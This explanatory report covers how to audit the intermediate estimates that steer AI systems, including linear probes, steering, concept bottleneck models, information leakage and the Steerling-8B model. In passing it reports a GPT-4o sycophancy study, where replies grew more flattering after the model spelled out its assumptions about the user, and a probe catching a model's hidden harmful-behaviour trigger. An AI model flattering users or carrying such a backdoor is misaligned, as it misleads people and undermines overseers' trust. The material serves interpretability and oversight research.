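# Auditing the intermediate estimates that steer an AI's behaviour

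## What an intermediate estimate is and what an audit of one must establish

Many AI systems form intermediate estimates, which are quantities a system computes between its input and its output and which may influence the output. For example, a recommender system predicts which posts a person will like, then ranks the posts. Driving software predicts where a cyclist is heading, then brakes or carries on. An audit of an intermediate estimate must establish what it measures and how much of the system's behaviour depends on it.

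For example, a user might tell a personal-advice chatbot that their boyfriend has deleted every photo of them and that they are struggling to make sense of it. The user may want comfort or a frank view of what the deletion probably means, and a reply that suits one wish will suit the other poorly. In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) gave a message like this to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and asked it to score its assumptions about the user on several scales from 0 to 1. The model scored the user's wish for emotional support at 0.85.

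That 0.85 is a stated estimate, meaning a model's description in words of its own estimate. In ordinary use nobody asks for one, so no such number appears. The replies may still depend on something inside the neural network that tracks whether a message calls for comfort. This would be an implicit estimate, which the network encodes in its activations (the numbers it computes internally while processing an input) without the designers having given it a place or a name. A designer could also build the chatbot in two parts, one that reads the message and writes a number into a field called "wants comfort", and another that uses the number to write the reply. That number is an explicit estimate, because the design gives it its own named place, where anyone with access to the system can read it.

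One chatbot could have all three, and they may disagree. For example, the field might hold 0.2 while the activations strongly indicate distress and the model outputs 0.6 when asked.

### Four questions for an auditor

The most basic question is whether the auditor can read the estimate. Reading an explicit estimate mostly requires permission to look at a field or a log. Reading an implicit one requires the network's activations and a method for decoding them. To get a stated estimate, the auditor only has to ask the model, but asking can change what the auditor is trying to measure. Cheng and colleagues found that replies could become more flattering after a model had spelled out its assumptions about the user.

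An audit must also establish that the estimate measures what its name says. A "wants comfort" field might instead respond to exclamation marks or the length of the message. The usual check is to compare the estimate with the truth on examples not used in training. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) caution in *Concept Bottleneck Models* that a model that has learned a spurious pattern can still score well if the test examples are themselves skewed. Whether a user wanted comfort or facts is also hard to check because only the user knows.

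An audit must establish what an estimate means and, separately, whether it affects the AI's output, because an estimate can be accurate and well named without affecting the output. The auditor tests for this effect with an intervention, changing the estimate and observing whether the output changes.

The last question is completeness, or whether anything else influences the replies in the same way as the estimate. If the part of the chatbot that writes replies also receives the user's message, it can respond to signs of distress without using the "wants comfort" field. An operator who sets that field to zero will then get cooler replies overall, but distressed users will still get warmer replies than calm users.

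### Three wirings

How well an estimate does on use and completeness depends on how the designers have connected it to the rest of the system. Koh and colleagues describe the possible designs for models that predict both human-readable concepts, such as a bone spur in a knee X-ray, and a final answer, such as the severity of arthritis.

In a display-only wiring, the network computes the concept and the answer separately from the same input. The concept shown beside the answer may be accurate, but editing it does not change the answer. Designers may build such systems because learning to predict the concepts can make the network better at its main task. In a side-path wiring, the model predicts the concept and then works out the answer from both the concept and the raw input. Editing the concept now affects the answer, but the input also affects it through a side path that bypasses the named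 estimate. In a true bottleneck, all information from input to output passes through a layer of named estimates.

A small sum shows how these differ under test. Let x be how distressed a message sounds, from 0 to 1. Let m be the chatbot's estimate that the user wants comfort, which it computes from x. Let y be the warmth of the reply, in points, and suppose that

y = a·m + b·x

Here a is the weight of the estimate and b is the weight of the side path. An auditor who raises m by 0.5 and leaves the message unchanged will see the warmth change by 0.5·a. That change doesn't depend on b, so the auditor can't learn b from this test.

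| Wiring | a | b | Change in warmth when m rises by 0.5 and x stays fixed | Change in warmth when x rises by 0.5 and m stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display-only | 0 | 5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Side path | 2 | 5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| True bottleneck | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Changing the estimate m is enough to identify the display-only system, but not to distinguish the side-path system from the bottleneck. The reply becomes one point warmer in both, even though the wording of the message affects the reply more than twice as much as the estimate does in the side-path system. Distinguishing them requires a second test that changes the message while holding m fixed.

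In statistical terms, the first test measures the link that the message's indirect effect depends on, meaning the effect that travels through m. The second measures the direct effect, which doesn't travel through m. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020) brought this distinction to language models to trace how gender bias flows through their components. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) uses the same terms for interventions on a single component, where the total effect includes every route by which a change spreads and the direct effect includes only the straight path from that component to the output.

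Real systems are more complicated than the sum. The input is a whole conversation rather than one number, and the estimate may matter for some conversations and not for others, in which case a has no single value. The two routes can also cancel. If a = 2, b = −2 and m always equals x, changing the message would not change the warmth of the reply, and an auditor who watched only inputs and outputs would conclude that distress made no difference.

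Completeness can still be measured. In *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, Debot and Marra (2025) switch off the side path by replacing its content with a value that does not depend on the input, then count how often the prediction stays the same. They found that models optimised only for accuracy relied heavily on the side path, some even when the named concepts contained everything the task required. They also point out that correcting the concepts may work very well in a model whose side path still carries much of the relevant information, as in the middle row of the table. This matters to anyone who relies on corrections because, as Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and Laguna (2026) observe in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, an edit to a concept often leaves the side path unchanged, so it still carries its earlier reading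 of the input.

### Reading an estimate out of a network

When nobody has given the estimate a named place, an auditor has to look for it in the activations. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model from Alibaba, has 28 layers, and each layer produces 3,584 unlabelled numbers for every token (a word or piece of a word) the model reads.

The standard tool is a linear probe, a simple classifier or regression trained to predict a property from a model's activations. Researchers collect messages for which they already have an answer, run them through the model, and record the activations at one layer. They then fit a weight for each activation so that the weighted sum, plus a constant, comes as close as possible to the answers. Cheng and colleagues built their probes this way, using scores that language models had given in words as the answers. A successful probe of theirs therefore shows that the activations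 contain the assessment a model would give of the user in words, but it doesn't show whether the user really wanted comfort.

This report uses two scores to evaluate probes. AUROC, which suits yes-or-no properties, is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen message with the property higher than a randomly chosen message without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. As Google's *ROC and AUC* explains, the score does not depend on any threshold, so an auditor cannot use it to work out how many cases a system with a particular threshold would catch. R² suits graded properties, such as a score between 0 and 1, and is roughly the share of the variation that the predictions account for. Its best possible value is 1.0, always predicting the average gives 0, and worse predictions give a negative value, according to scikit-learn's *r2_score*.

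### Present is not the same as used

A high score on either measure shows that information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it, because the probe never interacts with the model's output. As *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes, researchers first train the model on its own task, then separately train the probe on activations the model has already produced.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists several ways a probe can succeed even when the model doesn't use the information the probe detects. The information may be left over from earlier processing, and later layers may never use it. The probe may be detecting something that merely accompanies the property. A sufficiently flexible probe can also find patterns in noise, so careful researchers prefer simple probes and also train them on random labels to see how much of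 the score comes from the probe itself.

Some experiments support these worries. Belinkov describes one by Ravichander and colleagues, who trained models on data in which a linguistic property had the same value in every example. Probes could still learn to read the property from the activations, even though it could not help with the task. Elazar and colleagues removed properties such as parts of speech from a language model's activations, and found that removing a property a probe reads easily may have little effect on the model's performance. However, when Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe for grammatical number to adjust a model's activations, the model got better at making verbs agree with their subjects, so in that case the probe had found something the model used.

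A medical study shows how large the gap may be and how hard it is to interpret. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen 2.5 7B 400 short patient cases, 144 of which physicians had judged hazardous. The model flagged 65 of the 144 (45%) in its answers, while a linear probe on its activations separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982. Basu and colleagues conclude that the model encodes near-perfect knowledge that fails to reach its answers.

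The direction of that finding is believable, but the size of the gap is doubtful. An AUROC and a detection rate are different quantities, so subtracting one from the other is not meaningful. The mix of cases also matters. A physician wrote 200 of them, 132 of which involved a hazard, and the other 200 were real patient messages, only 12 of which did. A probe that could only tell the written cases from the real ones would already have an AUROC of about 0.83.

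For some purposes, an audit need only show that the estimate is present in the model. Barez and colleagues describe a model with a hidden trigger for harmful behaviour, in which a simple probe detected the triggered state with an AUROC above 0.99. Such a probe is useful as an alarm even if the model's behaviour does not depend on the exact direction the probe reads.

To get from presence to use, an auditor has to intervene, and for an implicit estimate the common method is steering. The probe's weights define a direction in the space of activations. While the model writes its output, researchers add a multiple of that direction to the activations:

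h′ = h + α·v

where h stands for the original activations, v for the direction and α for the strength of the push. Cheng and colleagues steered along their probes for emotional support and similar wishes, and the replies became more or less validating accordingly. They are careful about what follows from this. Some other, unidentified quantity may be doing the work, or the direction may capture features of wording that go along with a wish for comfort. Barez and colleagues likewise treat steering as evidence of influence and not as an explanation of the mechanism, since one push can alter several things at once.

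A negative result is even harder to interpret. If removing an estimate doesn't change the output, the model may hold a second copy elsewhere, and if steering fails, researchers may have pushed in the wrong direction. Basu and colleagues tried to repair the missed hazards by steering, and their strongest push corrected 19 of 79 misses while spoiling 4 of 65 correct detections. But they steered along the difference between hits and misses, which was only moderately aligned with the direction that separates hazardous cases from harmless ones (a similarity of 0.50, where 1 means identical). The experiment is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use the hazard signal. *Representation Without Control* (2026) recommends combining reading and steering as a stronger test than either alone, which seems right, though using both still doesn't establish completeness.

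### The case for explicit estimates, and the case against

All this labour makes explicit estimates look attractive. Supporters can claim that people can read them without a probe, correct them when they are wrong, log them for later investigation, and contest them. A user who could see "wants comfort: 0.85" could reply that they wanted the facts. Koh and colleagues provide some evidence that correction helps. When they simulated an expert fixing a model's mistaken concepts, the model's final answers became substantially more accurate. The claim matters to regulators too. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to notice malfunctions, and, as Basu and colleagues argue, such rules presume that noticing an error helps someone correct it.

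These benefits have different requirements. Reading and logging an estimate require only access to it. Contesting an estimate is pointless unless it measures what it is named for. Correcting one can fail to change the AI's behaviour if the AI doesn't use the estimate, or if the behaviour also depends on information the estimate leaves out.

The first objection to explicit estimates is that a visible number can mislead. People may trust a display-only estimate without good reason, and even in a bottleneck a predicted concept may carry information beyond what its name describes, a problem known as leakage. Explicit estimates can also reduce performance, though how much seems to vary. Koh and colleagues found no loss of accuracy on knee X-rays and some loss on identifying birds. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a language model built around named concepts.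 When its developers tried removing the part of its internal state that no concept accounted for, its score on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion, levelled off at about 0.31 instead of 0.36, and they put that part back.

Finally, a list of named estimates may omit something important, because designers choose the names in advance. For example, a chatbot with fields only for comfort and facts has nowhere to record that a user is in danger.

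## Concept bottleneck models: knee X-rays, birds and what the predicted concepts carry

Concept bottleneck models are the most direct attempt to give a neural network explicit estimates. They use the true-bottleneck wiring, in which the network predicts a number for each concept on the designers' list and a second stage computes the answer from those numbers alone. Researchers tried this with simpler models around 2009, but deep networks soon overtook them in accuracy. The idea returned when Koh and colleagues showed that a deep network with such a bottleneck could be about as accurate as one without it. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, point out that the same design now underlies systems in which a language model answers a fixed list of questions and a rule turns the answers into a decision, such as whether a software agent may take its next action.

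### Two stages and three ways to train them

Let x be the image, c the true concepts and y the true answer. The first stage, g, turns the image into predicted concepts, ĉ = g(x). The second stage, f, turns those into a predicted answer, f(ĉ). To build such a model, Koh and colleagues took an existing image network, resized one of its layers to have one unit per concept, and penalised the network during training when a unit's prediction differed from the true concept. Training requires images with concept labels, but the finished model needs only the image.

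A loss function measures how wrong a prediction is, and training adjusts the network to make the loss small. L_C is the loss on the concepts, summed over all concepts, and L_Y is the loss on the answer. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of combining the two.

| Training | What the first stage g minimises | What the second stage f minimises |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | L_C(g(x), c) | L_Y(f(c), y) |
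| Sequential | L_C(g(x), c) | L_Y(f(g(x)), y), with g already fixed |
| Joint | L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ·L_C(g(x), c) | The same sum, at the same time as g |

In independent training, the second stage learns from the true concepts and receives predicted ones only when the model is in use. In sequential training, it learns from the first stage's predictions, so it can adapt to that stage's recurring errors. In joint training, the two stages train together, and the first can change its concept predictions in whatever way improves the final answer.

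The weight λ controls how strongly training penalises that shift. At λ = 0, training ignores errors in the concepts, and the model is an ordinary network with a narrow layer. As λ grows very large, joint training approaches sequential training. Koh and colleagues chose the value that gave the best answers while keeping the concepts accurate, which was 1 for X-rays and 0.01 for birds. At 0.01, a mistake about one attribute of a bird adds a hundredth as much to the training loss as an equally large mistake about its species.

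### Knees, birds and their labels

The X-ray task uses 36,369 images of single knees from 4,172 people in the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a study of people who have knee osteoarthritis or are at risk of it. The model predicts a severity grade from 0 to 3. The ten concepts describe features that radiologists use to decide the grade, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space at particular places in the knee. Koh and colleagues dropped eight other features because each was absent from at least 95% of the X-rays.

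These labels are not fully reliable, because for most of the features the study's radiologists only examined people whose arthritis reached a certain grade at some visit. The researchers entered zero for everyone else. A zero for "bone spur" can therefore mean that nobody checked for one, and it is also a sign of a low grade.

The bird task uses 11,788 photographs of 200 species, with 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. Crowdworkers without expertise in birds supplied the labels, and they might disagree about whether a belly was red or rufous. Koh and colleagues resolved such disagreements by majority vote within each species, so if most crows in the data had black wings, every crow was labelled as having black wings. The resulting labels describe the species rather than the individual photograph. A network can therefore do well on them by recognising the species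 from its beak and predicting the wing colour that species usually has.

### What the bottleneck costs, and what a probe misses

The table gives the errors on images outside the training set. For X-rays the error is the root-mean-square error (RMSE), roughly how far a typical prediction is from the correct value. For birds it is the share of wrong predictions. The ordinary network has no concept units, so its concept errors are those of linear probes that Koh and colleagues trained on its activations.

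| Model | X-ray grade | X-ray concepts | Bird species | Bird attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 0.680 (probe) | 0.175 | 0.093 (probe) |
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.529 | 0.240 | 0.034 |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.527 | 0.243 | 0.034 |
| Joint | 0.418 | 0.543 | 0.199 | 0.031 |

On X-rays, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy and may have improved it slightly. A sequential model trained on about a quarter of the images matched the ordinary network trained on all of them. On birds, the joint model misidentified 19.9% of species, compared with 17.5% for the ordinary network, and the other two bottleneck models had even higher error rates. The lowest error rate on birds, 16.2%, came from a model that only displays its predicted concepts, so editing them has no effect on its answer.

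The concept columns compare explicit estimates with implicit ones. The probe got 9.3% of the bird attributes wrong, and the joint bottleneck got 3.1% wrong. This gap is more serious than it sounds. Koh and colleagues put the ratio of present to absent attributes at about 1 to 9, so always answering "absent" would be wrong only about 10% of the time, hardly more often than the probe. The F1 score, which gives no credit for correctly reported absences, was 0.92 for the bottleneck and 0.77 for the probe.

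The ordinary network may still have contained the information, since a linear probe can only find what a weighted sum of activations reveals. The bottleneck network also had the advantage of learning the attributes throughout training. Either way, if an auditor knows beforehand which concepts matter, training a network to predict them works better than looking for them afterwards.

### Correcting a concept

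Koh and colleagues simulated an expert's corrections by replacing predicted concepts with the dataset's labels and letting the second stage recompute the answer. On X-rays, correcting two concepts lowered the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Correcting all ten helps an independently trained model far more. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) measured an error of 0.44 for that model's second stage with predicted concepts and 0.16 with the true ones.

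Correction helps most with independent training, because the second stage learned from true concepts and a corrected value resembles its training inputs. In the other two schemes, the second stage learned from predicted concepts, which have a different distribution. With joint training, correction can fail. When Koh and colleagues lowered λ from 1 to 0.01 on X-rays, replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones made the answers slightly worse, because the second stage had come to depend on something in the units other than the concepts they were named for.

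A model's accuracy before its predicted concepts are corrected is a poor guide to how much correction will help. Koh and colleagues also tried a simpler, linear second stage on X-rays. It was about as accurate as the original before correction but improved less afterwards, and they could not explain why.

Correction also improved the bird models, but a large gain required correcting several groups of attributes. This evidence is weaker because the simulated expert supplied the attributes of the bird's species. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, notes that every species in this dataset has its own profile of attributes, so each correction partly reveals the species. Koh and colleagues describe the bird results as optimistic, since real experts make mistakes and birds of the same species vary.

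Mistaken corrections can reduce the benefit of correcting a model's concepts, or even make the model less accurate. Skirzyński and colleagues generated pictures of cartoon robots of two invented types, Glorps and Drents, with a known rule linking body parts to type. Perfect corrections raised a bottleneck model's accuracy from 84.5% to 92.0%, compared with 88% for an ordinary network. A simulated expert who was right about each body part 80% of the time raised it to 88.6% by correcting at most one concept per robot, but only to 86.0% by correcting every concept. When a language model made all the corrections, accuracy fell to 83.6%. The language model was also right about 80% of the time overall, but its errors were concentrated on whether the robot had knees, the concept that most often needed correcting.

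### Birds on the wrong background

Koh and colleagues also tested whether using concepts makes a model less reliant on misleading patterns. They cut each bird out of its photograph and pasted it onto a new background, using one kind of background for each species. Robins, for example, might always appear against the sky. For the test, they reassigned the backgrounds, so robins might now appear on grass. The ordinary network got 62.7% of species wrong, while the joint and independent bottleneck models each got 48.2% wrong.

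Koh and colleagues explain this by pointing out that many species share an attribute. A network learning "black wing" is trained on black wings against many backgrounds, so it is less likely to use the background as a clue. The protection was only partial, as the models got roughly 7% of attributes wrong on the altered photographs, or about eight per photograph, compared with 3% on the originals. Koh and colleagues do not expect an arbitrary list of concepts to help, because the concepts must be less strongly associated with the background than the species are.

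### How a correct concept can give away the answer

Concept units in the X-ray model with λ = 0.01 carried something other than their concepts. An invented example shows how this can happen even when every concept prediction is correct.

Suppose a model must distinguish two equally common bird species, both with black wings, and its only concept is "black wing". The true concept C is 1 for every bird, so it carries no information about the species Y. But the model outputs 0.91 for every bird of species A and 0.99 for every bird of species B. Both outputs round to 1, so concept accuracy is 100%, yet anyone who sees the unrounded output can identify the species.

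Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The unit is the bit, and one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. Write H(Y) for the uncertainty about the species, and H(Y|C) for what remains after learning C. Then

I(C;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|C) = 1 − 1 = 0 bits

I(Ĉ;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|Ĉ) = 1 − 0 = 1 bit

The predicted concept holds one bit about the species and the true concept holds none. The difference is leakage.

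Joint training rewards this behaviour. A common loss for yes-or-no predictions is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer. If the model output 0.99 for both species, its average concept loss would be 0.010, but the second stage could only guess the species, and its loss would be 0.693. Lowering the output for species A to 0.91 raises the average concept loss to 0.052 and lets the second stage cut its own loss almost to zero. With a weight of λ on the concept loss, this adds 0.042·λ to the total loss and removes almost 0.693, so the total falls for any λ below about 16. With outputs of 0.98 and 0.99, it would fall for any λ below about 130.

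Suppose a user looks at a bird of species A, agrees that its wing is black, and sets the concept to 1. The second stage has learned that high numbers mean species B, so it changes its answer to B. If users did this for every bird, accuracy would fall from 100% to 50%, even though everything they entered was true.

The test for a side path, in which an auditor changes the input while holding the estimate fixed, also misses leakage. If the auditor fixes the concept at 0.91 and swaps the photograph, the answer stays the same, because all the information passes through the named number. To catch the leak, the auditor has to vary the number within the range that counts as "yes". Moving it from 0.91 to 0.99 changes the predicted species, though both values mean that the bird's wing is black.

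### One concept doing the work of ten

Real models behave in much this way. Margeloiu and colleagues jointly trained X-ray models with a single concept in the bottleneck, one model for each of the ten concepts. For comparison, they trained predictors on the true value of each concept. One concept gives little information about the overall grade, and these predictors had errors of 0.59 to 0.80. The jointly trained models had errors of 0.44 to 0.50, close to the 0.42 of a joint model with all ten concepts. A predicted bone spur can hardly be a better guide to the grade than the real bone spur unless the prediction carries additional information. The jointly trained models used the λ that Koh and colleagues had chosen, so an unusually small weight does not explain the result.

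The independent and sequential models scored close to the yardstick, as expected, because their first stage isn't trained to help predict the grade. But the sequential models did slightly better than the true concept in nine of the ten cases. This is probably because a graded prediction of one feature also carries some information about the others, since a badly worn knee tends to look worn in several ways.

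Margeloiu and colleagues also examined which pixels in bird photographs influenced each concept prediction. For "wing pattern" the influential pixels covered the whole bird, and for "leg colour" they missed the leg. This happened with both joint and independent training. It fits the species-level labels, because a network that can recognise the species can predict leg colour without using the leg's pixels. But the evidence is fairly weak, since different methods for identifying influential pixels can disagree, and the researchers suspect that existing methods are poorly suited to concept bottlenecks.

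### Whether there was ever a bottleneck

In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) trace the problem to the training objective. The concept loss rewards a unit for containing enough information to predict its concept but does not penalise the unit for containing more. In the worst case, a single unit could encode the whole image and still satisfy the objective perfectly, because a real number can hold far more information than a yes or no.

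To check this, they left some of the factors needed for a task off the concept list and measured how much a model's internal representation still revealed about them. In Shapes3D, a set of simple rendered scenes, the task was to name an object's shape and the withheld factors were the colours of the floor and wall. An ordinary network's representation removed 45.5% of the uncertainty about these colours beyond what the concepts explained, compared with 18.1% for a concept bottleneck model. The bottleneck model also retained information about the viewing orientation, which was irrelevant to the task, so pressure to answer correctly doesn't account for all leakage. On bird photographs, both models retained the same small amount, 3.8%.

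The title slightly overstates the case, because independent training with rounded concepts does restrict what reaches the second stage, as Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge. Their criticism applies to the usual models, which pass on unrounded numbers.

### Measuring leakage

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, turned the comparison between true and predicted concepts into two scores. Concepts-task leakage (CTL) is extra information about the answer. For concept i,

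CTL_i = max(0, [I(ĉ_i; y) − I(c_i; y)] / H(y))

Dividing by H(y) keeps the score between 0 and 1. The black-wing model would score (1 − 0)/1 = 1, the maximum. If a predicted concept contains less information than the true one, the model has merely learned the concept badly, and the score is set to 0.

Interconcept leakage (ICL) is extra information about another concept:

ICL_ij = max(0, I(ĉ_i; ĉ_j) / √(H(ĉ_i)·H(ĉ_j)) − I(c_i; c_j) / √(H(c_i)·H(c_j)))

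Subtracting the second term corrects for concepts that go together in reality. If birds with black wings usually have black tails, the predictions for wings and tails should be related too, and only the relationship beyond that counts as leakage. Parisini and colleagues average each score over the concepts to get scores for the whole model.

CTL and ICL scores can distinguish between models that are equally accurate. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on a version of Shapes3D, with λ = 0.1 and λ = 0.01, and both reached 100% accuracy on the concepts and the task. When all the predicted concepts were replaced with true ones, the first model lost no task accuracy. The second, which had clearly higher CTL and ICL scores, fell 67 percentage points below what a second stage trained on true concepts could achieve. Across eight dataset settings, the correlation between CTL and such losses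 ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. An older leakage score did worse in every setting and showed no correlation with the losses on skin lesions.

According to Parisini and colleagues, if correcting an ordinary concept bottleneck model's predicted concepts to their true values makes its answers worse, that always indicates leakage, though leakage can also be present when the answers improve.

Skirzyński and colleagues ran this check without the true labels by rounding each of the model's concept predictions to yes or no. Rounding leaves each concept's yes-or-no value unchanged, so a model that used only those values should give the same answer as before. On robots whose concepts came from automated labelling, accuracy dropped by about as much as it did with true corrections. For the standard bottleneck model, correcting every concept with its true label had lowered accuracy from 71.9% to 53.6%. Most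 of that drop evidently came from removing the decimals and had little to do with which concepts were right.

A low leakage score based on predicted concepts is reassuring only if the model has been shown to use those concepts. One design in the same benchmark, an energy-based concept bottleneck model, is trained to score how well an image, a set of concepts and a label fit together. Skirzyński and colleagues describe how this model predicts the label from its encoding of the image until somebody corrects a concept. The concepts it displays are therefore not the reasons for its uncorrected answers, and they could be free of leakage simply because the label does not depend on them. With the automated labels, correcting at most one concept per robot cut the model's accuracy from 83.8% to 66.2%.

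### Remedies and their price

Some leakage comes from avoidable choices. Parisini and colleagues found that it grows when λ is small, when concepts are missing from the list, and when the second stage is too simple for the real relationship between concepts and answer. In the last two cases, the first stage adds the missing information to its concept predictions. Raising λ reduces leakage but does not eliminate it, and above about 10 in their experiments, training began to put too little weight on the task itself.

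They advise designers to start by training a second stage on the true concepts. If even a very flexible second stage predicts the answer poorly, the list of concepts is incomplete. They argue that designers who then cannot obtain more labelled concepts should conclude that the task does not suit a concept-based model. Few developers will welcome that conclusion, but the test takes little effort and they can run it before building anything else.

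The most direct way to remove leakage is to use hard concepts, where the model rounds each prediction to yes or no before passing it on. In the black-wing example, 0.91 and 0.99 both become 1, which removes the leaked bit. Accuracy also falls to 50%, the most that the concept alone allows. Rounding would not be enough in a model with many concepts, because eight yes-or-no values can distinguish more than 200 species, and joint training could turn some of them into a code. The two stages of hard models are therefore also trained independently. Parisini and colleagues found leakage scores indistinguishable from zero in such models.

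Almudévar and colleagues use a less drastic method, an information penalty. They add a term to the loss that minimises I(Z_j; X | C_j), the information that unit Z_j holds about the image X beyond its concept C_j. The penalty pulls each unit towards a fixed target, 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent, and training adds random noise to the unit. Two black-winged birds should then produce nearly the same value in the unit for black wings, and the noise should obscure any remaining difference. A weight, γ, controls how strict the penalty is.

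| Model | Accuracy on birds | Accuracy on Shapes3D | Uncertainty about withheld colours removed, Shapes3D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 77.4% | 100% | 45.5% |
| Concept bottleneck | 77.6% | 100% | 18.1% |
| Low γ | 78.3% | 100% | 2.5% |
| Medium γ | 77.4% | 32.2% | 0.2% |
| High γ | 73.5% | 30.1% | 0.0% |

On birds, the strictest penalty lowered accuracy by about four percentage points. Two variants that round their concepts scored 75.5% and 73.5%, so neither remedy has a clear advantage there. On Shapes3D, both remedies reduced accuracy to about 30%. Almudévar and colleagues do not regard this as a defect, because the lost accuracy had depended on information outside the concepts.

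In the row for low γ, the penalty had removed nearly all the information about the withheld colours, yet the model still named every shape correctly. The concepts alone support an accuracy of only about 30%, so information about the answer must still have been getting through in some other form. A measure that tracks particular withheld factors can miss this, so it would be sensible to also compare the model's accuracy with the highest accuracy the true concepts allow.

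Concept bottleneck models lose much less accuracy when the concepts fully determine the answer. Skirzyński and colleagues had models check completed Sudoku boards, where a board is valid exactly when it satisfies 27 rules, one for each row, column and block. Each model could decide a board or leave it to a human, and had to be right on 99% of those it decided. The standard bottleneck model, with the 27 rules as its concepts, decided about 80% of boards, while a network without concepts decided under 3%. Small concept errors still add up over 27 rules, and the bottleneck model's share fell to 59% when the researchers made the digits harder to read.

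### The case for leaving some leakage in

Real tasks rarely come with 27 known rules, and Espinosa Zarlenga defends leakage on this ground. Designers cannot foresee every concept a task will need, and they must pay to label each one on every training image. Methods that take their concepts from language models still trail ordinary networks in accuracy, which suggests that their lists are incomplete too. A list is incomplete when I(Y;X|C) is above zero, meaning that the image X holds information about the answer Y that the true concepts C lack. A model without leakage cannot use that information, however well it is trained. Espinosa Zarlenga cites user studies in which people put accuracy ahead of interpretability, and concludes that a practical model must let the missing information through. The developers of the language model built around named concepts made a similar choice when they put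 back the unexplained part of its internal state.

Espinosa Zarlenga trained bird models on only 22 of the 112 attributes. An independently trained model, with little or no leakage, named the species correctly 47.6% of the time. A model that added 500 unnamed units to the same 22 concepts reached 73.3%, and its concept predictions were almost as good.

The defence does not extend to every kind of leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. Divide the representation of each concept into a part C̄_i, which a correction overwrites, and a remainder R_i, which it leaves alone. The conditions are

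Sufficiency: I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C)

Localization: I(Y; C̄_i | R_i, Ĉ_−i) ≈ I(Y; C_i | C_−i)

where R stands for all the remainders together and "−i" means every concept except i. Sufficiency requires the remainders to hold everything the image reveals about the answer that the concepts do not. Localization requires what a concept contributes to the answer to sit in the part that a correction changes. The black-wing model fails because its information about the species lies in the very number that a user overwrites. If a separate unit held the same information, the user could confirm the black wing without losing the species.

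To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a loss that penalises wrong answers given after all the concepts have been set to their true values. This trains the second stage to work with corrected concepts and the remainders to supply whatever the concepts lack. Minimising this loss provably achieves sufficiency if corrections are already localised and the second stage is flexible enough. There is no comparable proof for localisation, but Espinosa Zarlenga suggests that it follows from the tendency of neural networks to learn simple solutions, because a network that ignored the corrected value would have to encode the same concept again somewhere else.

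The experiments support the claim that leakage and correction can coexist. The model with 500 unnamed units barely responded to corrections when trained without the extra loss, but with the loss its accuracy rose as users supplied more true concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five units that weighed most heavily in favour of each species. With the extra loss, an average of 4.31 of the five matched those in the independent model, compared with 2.01 without it. Two independent models trained from different random starts shared about the same number, 4.45.

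This is a good answer to the claim that leakage always makes corrections useless, but it is less convincing on whether the displayed concepts account for the output. Looking at the five largest weights leaves out the combined effect of 500 smaller ones, which the 26-point gap in accuracy suggests is large. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that an incomplete list of concepts cannot fully explain the predictions of any model, leaky or not. That seems to confuse the bird's species with the model's answer. The 22 concept values in a hard model cannot explain why the bird in the photograph is a cuckoo, but they completely determine why the model answered "cuckoo". Adding unnamed units improves accuracy, but the named concepts then no longer fully determine the answer. This is probably a good exchange for a birdwatcher but may not be for a patient contesting a diagnosis.

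Espinosa Zarlenga also grants that leakage can severely weaken corrections when new images differ from the training images, and that the second stage may exploit spurious patterns in the leaked information, but replies that every neural network has trouble with spurious patterns. That is true, but bottleneck models did better on the rearranged bird backgrounds because the concepts left out some of the background information, and 500 unnamed units may pass it to the second stage.

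## Steerling-8B: a language model built to pass through named concepts

In February 2026 the company Guide Labs released Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 1.35 trillion tokens. It applies the concept bottleneck to general text. A concept module sits between the network's last layer and the step that chooses words, and expresses the last layer's output as a mixture of concepts such as "Tenant-landlord Legal Relations". Guide Labs' release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), presents it as the first interpretable model that can trace any token it generates to concepts people understand. But its designers did not name most of its concepts, so it involves much the same trade-off as the bird classifier with 500 unnamed units.

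### From hidden state to word

Steerling-8B starts from a block of 64 blanks and fills them in over several passes, whereas most language models write one token after another. For each blank, the network produces a hidden state, h, which is the list of activations at its last layer. In an ordinary model, h goes straight to the output head, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score called a logit. Tokens with higher logits are more probable.

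Steerling-8B first splits h into three parts. A small network reads h and gives each of 33,732 labelled concepts an activation between 0 and 1. Another does the same for about 100,000 discovered concepts, which the model formed during training without labels. Each concept also has an embedding, a list of numbers as long as h that stays the same for every input. The module keeps the 32 strongest labelled concepts and the 128 strongest discovered ones, multiplies each embedding by its activation, and adds up the results. Whatever these sums fail to reproduce is the remainder:

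k̂ = Σ k_i·K_i  û = Σ u_j·U_j  ε = h − k̂ − û

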